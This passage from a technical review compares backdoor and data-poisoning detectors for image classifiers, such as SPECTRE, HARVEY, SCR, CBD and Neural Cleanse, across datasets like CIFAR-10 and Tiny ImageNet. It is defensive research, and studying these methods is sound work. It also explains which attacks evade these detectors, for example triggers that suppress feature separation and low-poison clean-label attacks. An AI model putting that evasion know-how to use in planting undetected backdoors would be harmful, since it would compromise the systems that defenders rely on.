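CCA-UD's main advantage is that it works across a wide range of poisoning levels. In the same tests, activation clustering did well when 20% to 30% of a class was poisoned, but failed below 10%. Above 50%, it flagged the wrong group as poisoned because the clean images were then the minority. However, the CIFAR-10 tests of CCA-UD poisoned no less than about 10% of the target class, several times the share in the 150-image attacks.

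### When poisoned images do not stand apart

The main objection to all these methods is that poisoned images need not form their own group. *Demon in the Variant* showed that cover images make the features of attacked and normal images more alike. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves attacked and normal images poorly separated. Abbasi and colleagues also conclude that classical data-cleaning tools work for reusable patches but work poorly for triggers that differ from image to image.

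Qi's group also designed two attacks to suppress the separation by changing only the training data. SPECTRE had found at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of the six earlier attacks, but found only 7% in one of the new attacks and none in the other. Activation clustering found none in either. Spectral signatures found 10% to 13%, not much better than the roughly 4% it would have caught by discarding the same number of images at random.

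The attacks became easier to detect when too many images were poisoned, and one of them succeeded only 76.5% of the time even without a defence. The poisoned images were hard to find without knowing which ones they were, but their features still differed somewhat from those of clean images when Qi's group used that knowledge to draw the best possible boundary between the two.

### Training a network to expose the poison

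Many of the same researchers proposed a remedy in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). They point out that earlier detectors train a network in the usual way and rely on the poisoned images standing out. But defenders control the training, so they can use it to force a difference between poisoned and clean images.

Their method, *confusion training*, adds clean images with random labels to training and gives them a large weight. These images stop the network from learning which objects belong to which labels. None of them contains the trigger, so the network still links the trigger to the target class. After training, the network predicts the given labels of most poisoned images but not those of most clean ones, so the poisoned images can be identified. On CIFAR-10, the method can work with as few as 250 to 2,000 clean images.

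*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) presents HARVEY, a method that needs no clean images. HARVEY trains a network to learn the backdoor and little else, which is possible because networks usually learn a trigger more easily than real objects. After a short initial training, it selects the half of the images whose given labels the network predicts most confidently. This half contains most of the poisoned images. HARVEY then trains a new network on this half and makes it *unlearn* the other half by raising its loss on those images. Selecting again with the new network yields a higher share of poisoned images, and each further round strengthens the backdoor.

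In the end, HARVEY treats an image as poisoned if the network gives its label a probability above 0.5. This also flags many clean images of the target class, so HARVEY uses a network from the first round, which still recognises some ordinary objects, to separate these from the poisoned ones.

HARVEY found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images in every test on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the whole process took less than twice as long as ordinary training. The false-positive rate varied much more. For a fixed patch, Zhao and Wressnegger's figures imply that HARVEY discarded about 9% of the clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.05% of the clean Tiny ImageNet images. Most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images in CIFAR-10. The attacks that defeated the older detectors used only 150 poisoned images, and a backdoor is easier to amplify when there are more examples of it.

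### Comparing each image with its own clean version

The newest method, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), keeps ordinary training and improves the comparison. It approximates each image's features by a weighted average of the features of 30 clean images from the same class, with weights chosen for each image. It then subtracts this average and looks for a direction that many images' remainders share. An unusual clean image can also leave a large remainder, but it should not point in the shared direction.

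SCR first compares the strength of this shared shift between classes. It inspects individual images only in classes where the shift is more than ten median absolute deviations above the median. In those classes, it flags images whose remainders extend unusually far in the shared direction.

The table gives average detection and false-positive rates from their comparison, which covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets. SCAn is the detector from *Demon in the Variant*.

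| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

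Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE an advantage by supplying the target class and the number of poisoned images. The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, confusion training found 83% to 100% of the poisoned images in ten attacks and none in the other two.

SCR found at least 98.6% of the poisoned images in one of the two attacks designed by Qi's group. However, the CIFAR-10 version contained 500 poisoned images instead of 150, and the original experiments had shown that using more poisoned images makes these attacks easier to detect. Even SPECTRE found 83% of the poisoned images in this version.

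The class comparison keeps SCR's false alarms low. Without it, SCR flagged 47% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 63% on Tiny ImageNet, whereas the full method removed no images from the unpoisoned version of any of the three datasets.

Even a low false-positive rate can mean a substantial loss of clean images from the attacked class, because one class makes up only 10% of CIFAR-10 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet. If all the false positives fell in the attacked class, SCR discarded about a fifth of that class's clean images on CIFAR-10 and almost half on Tiny ImageNet. After retraining, accuracy on the attacked class was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than after a perfect removal, although overall accuracy hardly changed.

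SCR also assumes that the attacker has only one target class, and it requires more clean images as the number of classes grows. At 30 images per class, a defender needs 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

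## How much do detection and false-positive rates change between datasets?

The same detector's detection rate can differ between datasets by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 80, and its false-positive rate can differ by more than 60 points. Detectors often do worst on colour photographs, but some do worst on traffic signs, and at least one does best on photographs.

Researchers who compare datasets usually also choose a different network for each one and often poison a different share of the images, so a difference in detection or false-positive rates between two datasets can have several causes.

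### A detector that comes with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents the first *certified* backdoor detector, which is proven to catch every attack of a certain kind. The detector inspects whole models and relies on the fact that most triggers still work when the image contains a little random noise. If the trigger is also a small change, a clean image is close to its triggered version, so adding random noise to the clean image sometimes makes the model assign it to the target class.

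CBD measures this in three steps.

1. Take one correctly classified image from each of the *K* classes.
2. Make 1,024 noisy copies of each image, using noise with standard deviation σ, and record the share of copies that the model assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the *K* images. The largest average is the model's score.

In a clean model with four classes, nearly all the copies might keep their original class, so each class receives about a quarter of them and the score is about 0.25. In a backdoored model, the target class might receive all the copies of its own image and 40% of the copies from each of the other three classes. The score is then (1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4, or 0.55.

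The defender also needs to know which scores are normal. Xiang, Xiong and Li assume that the defender has no trustworthy model for the task, only a small set of clean images. The defender uses these to train *N* clean *shadow models* (100 in most of the tests) and computes their scores. If *n* of them score lower than the suspect model, then

*p* = 1 − (1 + *n*) / (*N* + 1),

and CBD raises an alarm if *p* is at most 0.05. With 100 shadow models, the suspect has to score higher than at least 95 of them.

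Shadow models are trained on few images, and some have unusually high scores, which can make CBD miss backdoors. The defender can therefore treat the highest-scoring fraction β of the shadow models as outliers. With β at 0.2, the suspect model's score only has to exceed those of 76 of the 100 shadow models for CBD to flag it.

This raises the detection rate but weakens the limit on false positives. As the number of shadow models grows, the limit approaches α + (1 − α)β, where α is the alarm threshold of 0.05. This limit is 5% when β is 0 and 24% when β is 0.2. It also assumes that properly trained clean models tend to score lower than shadow models, as they did on all four datasets tested.

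The proof of detection covers every trigger whose size Δ satisfies

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Here Δ is the largest distance the trigger moves any of the *K* images, and *s* is the shadow score that the suspect model's score must exceed. The robustness π is the share of an image's noisy triggered copies that still receive the target class, taken for the image where this share is lowest. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 1, *s* is 0.5 and π is 0.9, CBD will detect any trigger with Δ below 1.28. The condition is therefore easier to meet when the trigger is small and robust. A defender can't check it for a particular suspect model without knowing the trigger.

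The main test used 50 backdoored and 50 clean models for each dataset. Every trigger was a random pattern with a size of at most 0.75. The table gives the share of backdoored models that CBD detected and, in brackets, the share that the proof guarantees.

| Dataset | Detection rate (guaranteed) | False-positive rate | Clean accuracy of the clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% (98%) | 0% | 98% |
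| SVHN | 100% (84%) | 0% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% (98%) | 6% | 78% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72% (40%) | 10% | 47% |

Detection was clearly harder on Tiny ImageNet. The measured rate there was 72% across 50 models, so the true rate is plausibly between roughly 58% and 83%, well below the other three results. The evidence that false-positive rates differ is weaker. CBD flagged five clean models on Tiny ImageNet and none on GTSRB, but a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the true rates were equal.

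The large drop came between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which are both datasets of colour photographs. CIFAR-10 was about as easy as the traffic signs and house numbers (SVHN), and its guaranteed rate was higher than SVHN's. All these rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the values of σ and β that worked best on each dataset.

### Five detectors on the same models

In a second experiment, Xiang and colleagues compared CBD with two trigger inversion methods, Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, and with MNTD, a learned detector. They used three triggers: the small square from *BadNets*, a faint chessboard and a blended pattern. They tested 20 backdoored models for each combination of trigger and dataset, and set the thresholds of K-Arm and MNTD to give a 5% false-positive rate on each dataset. They left out Tiny ImageNet because it required too much computation.

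Averaged over the three triggers, CBD with β set to 0 caught 83% of the backdoored models on GTSRB, 85% on SVHN and 65% on CIFAR-10, with no false alarms. K-Arm caught all of them on GTSRB, 78% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on SVHN. Neural Cleanse did best on SVHN, where it caught 92% but also flagged 40% of the clean models. It caught 63% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on GTSRB. MNTD caught 88% on CIFAR-10 but 12% on SVHN and 7% on GTSRB, hardly more than its false-positive rate.

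A fifth detector, which used CBD's score with a threshold set to flag 5% of clean models, caught 98% of backdoored models on GTSRB, 97% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-10. All five detectors examined the same models, so the order of difficulty can't depend on the datasets alone.

Raising β to 0.2 increased CBD's detection rate by 10 to 13 percentage points on all three datasets. It caused no false positives on GTSRB or SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 the false-positive rate rose to 25%, about the 24% that the theory allows. Training the shadow models on only 100 images per class brought the CIFAR-10 false-positive rate back to 0%, but reduced detection of the square trigger from 75% to 35%. Changing the calibration data can therefore shift both rates as much as changing the dataset.

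### Six datasets with two classes each

Datasets also differ in their number of classes. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) removes this difference by training every model to distinguish just two classes. Neural Cleanse can't scan such a model because it needs many classes to identify an unusually small mask.

The detector examines each class separately. For each clean image, it searches for the smallest change that flips the label, then applies that change to the other images in the class and records the share whose labels also flip. The average of these shares is the class's *expected transferability*. A change tailored to one image rarely works on another in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the smallest change is often the trigger, which works on nearly all of the images.

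The detector raises an alarm when the expected transferability exceeds ½, whatever the dataset. To see why, take two random images of a class. Let *M* be the probability that each image's change flips the other image, and *N* the probability that neither change does. Then

expected transferability = ½ + ½(*M* − *N*).

If *M* is 0.1 and *N* is 0.7, as might happen in a clean model, the result is 0.2. A trigger that works on every image brings *M* close to 1 and *N* close to 0, so the result is close to 1.

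The researchers trained models on 45 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and on 20 pairs from each of the other five datasets. They ran two versions of the search, one for patterns added to the pixel values and one for patches that replace part of the image.

| Dataset | Colour | Added patterns: detected | Added patterns: clean models flagged | Patches: detected | Patches: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
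| MNIST | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Not tested | 1 of 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Not tested | 2 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 6 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| STL-10 | Yes | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Yes | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The detector found all 40 added patterns in the greyscale models and 96 of the 105 (91%) in the colour models. The patch search flagged 7.5% of the clean greyscale models and 10.5% of the clean colour models. These gaps are much smaller than CBD's drop on Tiny ImageNet, and the difference in false positives could easily be due to chance.

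The comparison of detection rates is also partly unfair because some colour datasets had a stricter test. With added patterns, the models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 had a backdoor for each of their two classes, and a model counted as detected only if the method found both. The greyscale models had one backdoor each. Tiny ImageNet is the best dataset to compare with them because its models also had only one, and the method missed 3 of 20.

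The study also found that no single threshold worked on every dataset for the scores of older detectors. The masks that Neural Cleanse recovers were generally larger on STL-10, whose images measure 96 × 96 pixels, than on CIFAR-10, for both backdoored and clean classes. With a threshold chosen for each dataset, the older scores separated most backdoored classes from clean ones. Some published differences between datasets may therefore come from thresholds that researchers tuned on one dataset and reused on another.

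### Incoming images from five datasets

Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, tested a detector of triggered images on data ranging from handwritten digits to the full ImageNet. The detector's first check flags an image if the size of its features is unusual for every class. The second passes the features to a new classifier, which the defender has trained on clean images, and flags the image if the new label differs from the original.

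The table shows the range of results for the models on each dataset.

| Dataset | Backdoored models | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 90% to 91% | 3.1% to 10.7% |
| GTSRB | 3 | 21% to 100% | 4.4% to 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 9.0% to 9.4% |
| YouTube Face | 4 | 90% to 100% | 11.3% to 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 1 | About 88% | Not reported |

On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 72% to 63%, so the detector must have rejected about one in eight of the photographs that the model classified correctly, which is close to the false-positive rate on faces. Fu and colleagues attribute these high rates to the large number of classes in the two datasets, which left few clean images per class for training the new classifier.

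The false-positive rates for the two MNIST models span almost the whole range in the table. The model with the higher rate had 89% clean accuracy, while the other had 97%. On GTSRB, the detector caught every image with a moving square but only 21% of those with a photo filter. The trigger and the quality of the model therefore mattered at least as much as the dataset.

STRIP, which blends each incoming image with others, reversed the expected order on these models. At a false-positive rate of 3%, it missed 43% and 99% of the triggered images on the two MNIST models, practically all on the two GTSRB models it was tried on, and only 22% on the one CIFAR-10 model. The 99% is a special case because that backdoor made the model label each digit as the next one up, so the target class depended on the digit, which blending obscures.

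*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) ranks the datasets in yet another order by STRIP's detection rate. On one of the networks, STRIP detected an average of 49% of triggered traffic signs (GTSRB) and 35% of triggered CIFAR-10 images across seven attacks, with a false-positive rate of 7% on both datasets. For the *BadNets* trigger, it detected 98% on GTSRB but only 63% on CIFAR-10.

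The datasets on which a detector fails can depend on the trigger. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) used the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovers to check incoming images, with a false-positive rate of 10%. This caught nearly all images with simple triggers on every dataset. When the trigger differed for each image, the method was ineffective on traffic signs and on the celebrity faces of CelebA. It had almost no effect against the warping trigger of *WaNet* on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CelebA, because Neural Cleanse misjudged the backdoored models.

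### Over 3,000 experiments on three datasets

The review by Abad and colleagues is the largest comparison between datasets. They surveyed 183 papers and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks and four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training images, and also tested each defence on unpoisoned data.

The survey helps to explain why good comparisons are rare. Most papers test their defence on about three datasets and one to three types of network. Most also don't discuss how the defence behaves when there is no attack, which a false-positive rate would measure. About 58% consider an attacker who knows about the defence.

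To measure how much a defence varies between datasets, Abad's group introduced the *mean absolute difference score* (MADS). For each combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, they compare the attack success rates that remain on the datasets after the defence has run. If ASRᵢ is the rate on dataset *i*, μ the average over the datasets and |D| the number of datasets, the variation is

(1 / |D|) Σᵢ |ASRᵢ − μ|,

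and MADS is the average of this quantity over all the combinations. For example, if the attack still succeeds on 10% of MNIST images, 20% of CIFAR-100 images and 60% of ImageNet images, the average is 30%. The differences from it are 20, 10 and 30 percentage points, so the variation is 20 points.

Most defences varied considerably. Only three had scores near zero. On ImageNet-1K, two of these reduced the model's clean accuracy to almost nothing, and the third did not produce a working result. A low score can therefore mean that a defence makes the model unusable wherever the attack would otherwise succeed.

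Clean accuracy after the defence generally fell sharply from MNIST to CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift, which developers apply before training, worked well on ImageNet-1K, keeping attack success at 1% or less and clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. It did much worse on the smaller CIFAR-100, where it left the models with an average accuracy of only 9% to 13%.

Two of the defences were detectors. Spectral signatures checks training images, and SCALE-UP checks incoming ones. On CIFAR-100, both preserved much of the clean accuracy, but with 0.5% of the images poisoned, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time after spectral signatures and 49% after SCALE-UP. With 20% poisoned, these rates rose to 95% and 84%.

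These experiments provide little information about detection and false-positive rates, because they mostly measured attack success and clean accuracy after the defence. A defence can lower the attack success rate by detecting the attack, but also by repairing or damaging the model.

A separate trial measured detection with three model detectors, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. The detectors usually found BadNets backdoors but missed those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The trial used ten poisoned models and no clean ones, so it couldn't measure false-positive rates. It also covered only MNIST and CIFAR-100, and UNICORN couldn't process greyscale images without changes.

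Narcissus and another attack, AdvDoor, barely worked on MNIST, so a detector that finds nothing in an MNIST model they targeted has not really failed. These attacks can also inflate MADS, because they rarely succeed on MNIST whatever the defence does, and any success on the other datasets then counts as variation.

Abad's group kept every defence at its default settings, which they say probably understates how well several of them work. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, so differences between datasets in single runs will include some random variation.

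### Where photographs are not the hardest case

Kolouri and colleagues report one of the clearest results supporting the usual view. They compared their probe images with a simplified version of Neural Cleanse, which had an AUROC of 0.94 on MNIST, 0.74 on GTSRB and 0.59 on CIFAR-10.

Other comparisons don't show this pattern. In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) tested six detectors on models with white-patch backdoors. One was their own, which flags a model if its final-layer features correlate strongly with those of a known backdoored model. On CIFAR-10, the detectors' AUROC was at most 0.05 lower than on MNIST, and ABS scored 0.83 on both. All six did worse on average on the TrojAI competition's synthetic traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. Hossain and Oates attribute this to deeper networks and more varied triggers rather than to the images.

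Yang and colleagues give the best example of traffic signs causing more false alarms than photographs. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD both flagged more clean models on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. MM-BD still did so with class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), Yang and colleagues' change to the search.

MM-BD also missed more backdoors on the traffic-sign dataset, GTSRB. Averaged over the seven triggers that Yang's group used on all three datasets, it identified the backdoor and its target class in 78% of CIFAR-10 models, 69% of Tiny ImageNet models and 59% of GTSRB models. The rates with CSO were 86%, 82% and 80%, which are higher and vary less between datasets.

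These rates come from unusually difficult attacks. Yang and colleagues poisoned as few images as they could while keeping attack success near 90%. For the *BadNets* trigger, they poisoned 0.1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but 1% in Tiny ImageNet. UNICORN caught only 54% of the *BadNets* backdoors on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% in its original paper, where 5% of the images were poisoned.

Yu and colleagues tested eight detectors, including their own DFBScanner, on four datasets. Neural Cleanse detected all the backdoors on MNIST with no false positives, but those models contained only *BadNets* backdoors, which it was designed to find. The other datasets included a wider range of attacks, and it detected 53% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 54% on GTSRB and 70% on Tiny ImageNet, where its false-positive rate was 16%.

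In the test by Yang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged 90% of clean Tiny ImageNet models, a false-positive rate 74 percentage points higher than Yu's group found with the same method and image collection. Yu's group tuned the threshold for each network and dataset, whereas Yang's group kept the original settings and used only 40 of the 200 classes and ten clean models.

Changing the attack can lower detection rates more than any change of dataset did in these studies. BARBIE caught nearly all the backdoored CIFAR-10 models in its designers' main test. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that needs few poisoned images, and BARBIE detected only 2% of CIFAR-10 models with this backdoor while flagging 7.3% of clean ones.

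### Rates by method and dataset

Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate, in percent and rounded to whole numbers. A dash means the test produced no figure. The upper rows cover tests of whole models and the last four cover tests of incoming images, so false-positive rates are not comparable between the two groups.

Two methods have neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. For Universal Litmus Patterns, the table gives the AUROC with ten probes instead. For functional attribution, it gives the defence effectiveness rating, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is useless.

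| Method | Tested by | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD, random patterns | Xiang and colleagues (2023) | – | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 6 | 72 / 10 |
| CBD, three common triggers, β = 0 | Xiang and colleagues (2023) | – | 85 / 0 | 83 / 0 | 65 / 0 | – |
| K-Arm | Xiang and colleagues (2023) | – | 70 / 5 | 100 / 5 | 78 / 5 | – |
| MNTD | Xiang and colleagues (2023) | – | 12 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 88 / 5 | – |
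| Neural Cleanse | Xiang and colleagues (2023) | – | 92 / 40 | 48 / 20 | 63 / 20 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | Yu and colleagues | 100 / 0 | – | 54 / 13 | 53 / 18 | 70 / 16 |
| Neural Cleanse | Yang and colleagues | – | – | 67 / 38 | 63 / 28 | 58 / 90 |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | Yang and colleagues | – | – | 77 / 26 | 78 / 30 | 64 / 72 |
| MM-BD | Yu and colleagues | 60 / 23 | – | 41 / 18 | 33 / 29 | 34 / 16 |
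| MM-BD | Yang and colleagues | – | – | 59 / 24 | 78 / 14 | 69 / 22 |
| MM-BD with CSO | Yang and colleagues | – | – | 80 / 14 | 86 / 4 | 82 / 12 |
| BARBIE, any source class | Zhang and colleagues | 100 / 2 | – | 100 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 99 / 6 |
| BARBIE | Yu and colleagues | 95 / 15 | – | 87 / 62 | 86 / 62 | 92 / 68 |
| DFBScanner | Yu and colleagues | 100 / 0 | – | 98 / 1 | 90 / 7 | 98 / 7 |
| Expected transferability, added patterns, two classes | Xiang and colleagues (2022) | 100 / 0 | – | – | 100 / 0 | 85 / 0 |
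| Expected transferability, patches, two classes | Xiang and colleagues (2022) | – / 5 | – | – | 100 / 13 | 95 / 20 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns (AUROC) | Kolouri and colleagues | 1.00 | – | 0.90 to 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| STRIP | Gao and colleagues | 98 to 100 / 1 | – | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 | – |
| STRIP | Fu and colleagues (2020) | 1 to 57 / 3 | – | 0 / 3 | 78 / 3 | – |
| Feature check with a second classifier | Fu and colleagues (2020) | 90 to 91 / 3 to 11 | – | 21 to 100 / 4 to 5 | 100 / 9 | – |
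| Functional attribution (rating) | Keenan and colleagues | – | – | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

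## Why are colour natural images harder than digits and traffic signs?

When photographs are harder, the most likely reason is that their classes are less alike, which makes a backdoor's trace stand out less. Larger images, more classes and overlap between classes probably also make detection harder. There is no good evidence that colour itself matters. For some detectors, digits and traffic signs are harder than photographs.

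### Clean classes that differ from one another

In the earlier invented example of Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, the nine clean classes had mask sizes between 47 and 55, and the target class, with a mask size of 12, had an index of about 10.4.

Now suppose the ten masks have sizes 50, 70, 30, 62, 41, 55, 78, 36, 47 and 12. The median is 48.5, close to the earlier value, but the median distance from it is 13 instead of 2.5. The last class has an index of 36.5 / (1.4826 × 13), or about 1.9, which is below the threshold of 2. The model therefore passes, even though the target's mask is as small as before.

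Here, the target's mask would raise an alarm only if it were smaller than 10. If the clean classes varied so much more that 1.4826 times the median distance exceeded half the median mask size, no backdoor could raise an alarm, because a mask can't be smaller than zero.

This kind of variation hides backdoors but does not by itself cause false alarms. If every class's distance from the median triples, every index stays the same. A false alarm occurs only when one clean class lies much further from the median than the others.

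Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that uneven classes matter. Their penalty on patterns that resemble a class's own features raised MM-BD's detection rates on all three datasets and narrowed the gap between the best and worst datasets from 19 percentage points to 6. However, detection was worst on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, so uneven classes are not unique to photographs of animals and objects.

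### Photographs that resemble the trigger

A white square in the corner of an MNIST image is unlike anything in the clean data, where the corners are black. A photograph may already have a white corner because of a cloud or a wall. If such photographs appear in training with their correct labels, the network can't predict the target class from a white corner alone.

In a 2023 study of trigger size, position and colour, Abad and colleagues found that the background affects whether an attack works. On MNIST, white squares in the corners worked, but black ones rarely did. In the middle, where the square overlaps the digit, both colours had an effect only at the largest size, 8% of the image's width and height. On Tiny ImageNet, corner triggers mostly had a success rate of around 0%, though a large green square reached up to 40%. Most of the networks were pretrained, and the researchers retrained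 little more than the final layers, which may have made small triggers harder to learn.

The success of a very faint trigger also depends on the pixels around it. Xiang and colleagues changed four random pixels in CIFAR-10 images and found that the attack success rate fluctuated widely when the change was small. They suspect that some of the chosen pixels had noisy surroundings in most of the poisoned images, so the network learned the trigger poorly.

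These results concern the attack's success, and they could mean that detection is either easier or harder. If the trigger gets lost in the photographs, the attacker can poison more images, which gives a defender with the training data more of them to find. When Yang's group poisoned as few images as possible, a one-pixel trigger needed 0.5% of the training images on CIFAR-10, 1.1% on GTSRB and 5% on their 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet. The group used a different network for each dataset, so the images may not be the only reason for the increase.

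A trigger could also escape detection by resembling the target class. Yang and colleagues tested this with "dog" as the target class, blending a random 8 × 8 piece of a dog's face into each poisoned CIFAR-10 image. At the strongest setting, the features of triggered images were almost as similar to those of real dogs (0.64 on their scale) as real dogs' features were to one another (0.67). MM-BD with their modification still detected 90% of these backdoors, and all of them at the four weakest settings. This is a severe test because the modification steers the search away from the target class's own features. It covered only one target class, but it suggests that a backdoor can be detected even when its trigger resembles the target class.

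Trigger-like details in photographs can also cause false alarms through natural vulnerabilities in clean models. But clean MNIST models have such vulnerabilities too, so these details can't be the whole explanation.

### A larger search

Trigger inversion has to fit more values on larger images. For each class, Neural Cleanse fits one mask value per pixel, shared by all colour channels, and one pattern value for each channel of each pixel. The table gives the totals for the image sizes in *Universal Soldier* and for Tiny ImageNet.

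| Dataset | Mask values | Pattern values | Total per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (28 × 28, grey) | 784 | 784 | 1,568 |
| CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (32 × 32, colour) | 1,024 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64, colour) | 4,096 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224, colour) | 50,176 | 150,528 | 200,704 |

Image size affects the number of values to search for much more than colour does. Colour only doubles the number, from two values per pixel to four, while enlarging a colour image from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 multiplies it by 49. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB have the same total number of values, so this can't explain any difference between them.

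A larger search could cause both kinds of error. With more pixels to change, the optimiser has more ways to mislead a clean model with a pattern that covers only a tiny share of the image, and more chances to settle on a pattern other than the planted trigger. However, the number of pixels is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the penalty on the mask pushes most of its values towards zero and many neighbouring pixels have similar effects.

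Xiang and colleagues point out that a fixed limit on mask size may not suit images of another size. The anomaly index avoids this problem because doubling every mask size leaves it unchanged.

The two-class experiment by Xiang's group comes closest to testing the effect of image size. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both have ten classes of animals and vehicles, but STL-10's images have nine times as many pixels. The detector missed more backdoors on STL-10 but did not raise more false alarms. STL-10 also has far fewer labelled training images, which could explain some of the misses.

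### More classes

A detector that tests every class has more chances to raise a false alarm when there are more classes. If each clean class independently has the 2.3% chance of a false alarm that a normal distribution implies, the chance of at least one in a model with *K* classes is

1 − 0.977^*K*.

The predicted share of clean models flagged is 21% for 10 classes, 63% for 43 and 99% for 200. The table compares these predictions with the shares that Neural Cleanse flagged with its original threshold (Yang and colleagues) and with tuned thresholds (Yu and colleagues).

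| Dataset | Classes | Predicted | Yang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 28% | 18% |
| Tiny ImageNet subset | 40 | 61% | 90% | – |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | 38% | 13% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 99% | – | 16% |

The number of classes alone does not determine the rate. Yang's group found very different rates on the Tiny ImageNet subset and GTSRB, although the two differ by only three classes. The small number of models and the different networks may explain part of the gap.

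Real mask sizes often don't follow the assumed normal distribution, because they can't fall below zero. The chance of an unusually small mask may therefore be well above or below 2.3%. The classes are also not independent, because they share one network, one median and one median distance. If that distance happens to be small, the index rises for every class at once, so false alarms cluster in a few models and fewer models have at least one alarm than the formula predicts.

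A defender can raise the threshold to allow for the number of classes. Under the same assumptions, a 5% false-positive rate would need a threshold of about 2.6 for 10 classes, 3.0 for 43 and 3.5 for 200. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors. The six backdoored models in the first Neural Cleanse tests all had an index above 3, but a threshold of 3.5 might have missed some of them. The formula for the pair test by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis already corrects for the number of classes.

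More classes also help in one respect, because a detector that compares classes needs enough clean ones to establish what is normal. Xiang's group note that accuracy falls when there are only a few.

### Classes that overlap

If a model already mistakes many cats for dogs, a pattern that makes it label cats as dogs is easier to find. In the pair test, the search stops when 80% of the source images receive the target label. If the model already labels 30% of the cats as dogs, the pattern only has to change the label of another 50% of the cats, so it may be small enough to look like a backdoor.

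Xiang and colleagues suggest a correction for this initial confusion. As the search proceeds, they record the size of the pattern and the share of images it has moved. They fit a curve to these points, extend it backwards to estimate how large a pattern would have produced the initial confusion, and add that estimate to the final size. For example, if the search ends at a size of 0.9 and the estimate is 0.4, the corrected size is 1.3.

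On CIFAR-10, with the strictest threshold tested, this correction raised the detection rate for four-pixel triggers from 84% to 96%, a difference of only three models out of 25. The test flagged no clean models without the correction, so the experiment could not show whether the correction reduces false alarms. It may help detection by removing misleadingly small patterns from the values that define what is normal.

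The correction fails if two classes are similar but the model rarely confuses them. A small pattern may still make the model classify one as the other, and there is little initial confusion to correct for.

Overlap also lowers accuracy on clean images. Abad and colleagues trained the same four network designs, without a backdoor, on three datasets. Accuracy was 98.5–99.1% on MNIST, 85–97% on CIFAR-10 and 22–84% on Tiny ImageNet. A network that is often wrong has less distinct features for each class, so a detector can model its normal behaviour less precisely.

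There is some evidence of this within a single dataset. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues' detector raised more false alarms on the less accurate of two MNIST models, though the models also had different backdoors. For patches, the gap between ImageNette and ImageNet in the PatchGuard++ tests is stronger evidence.
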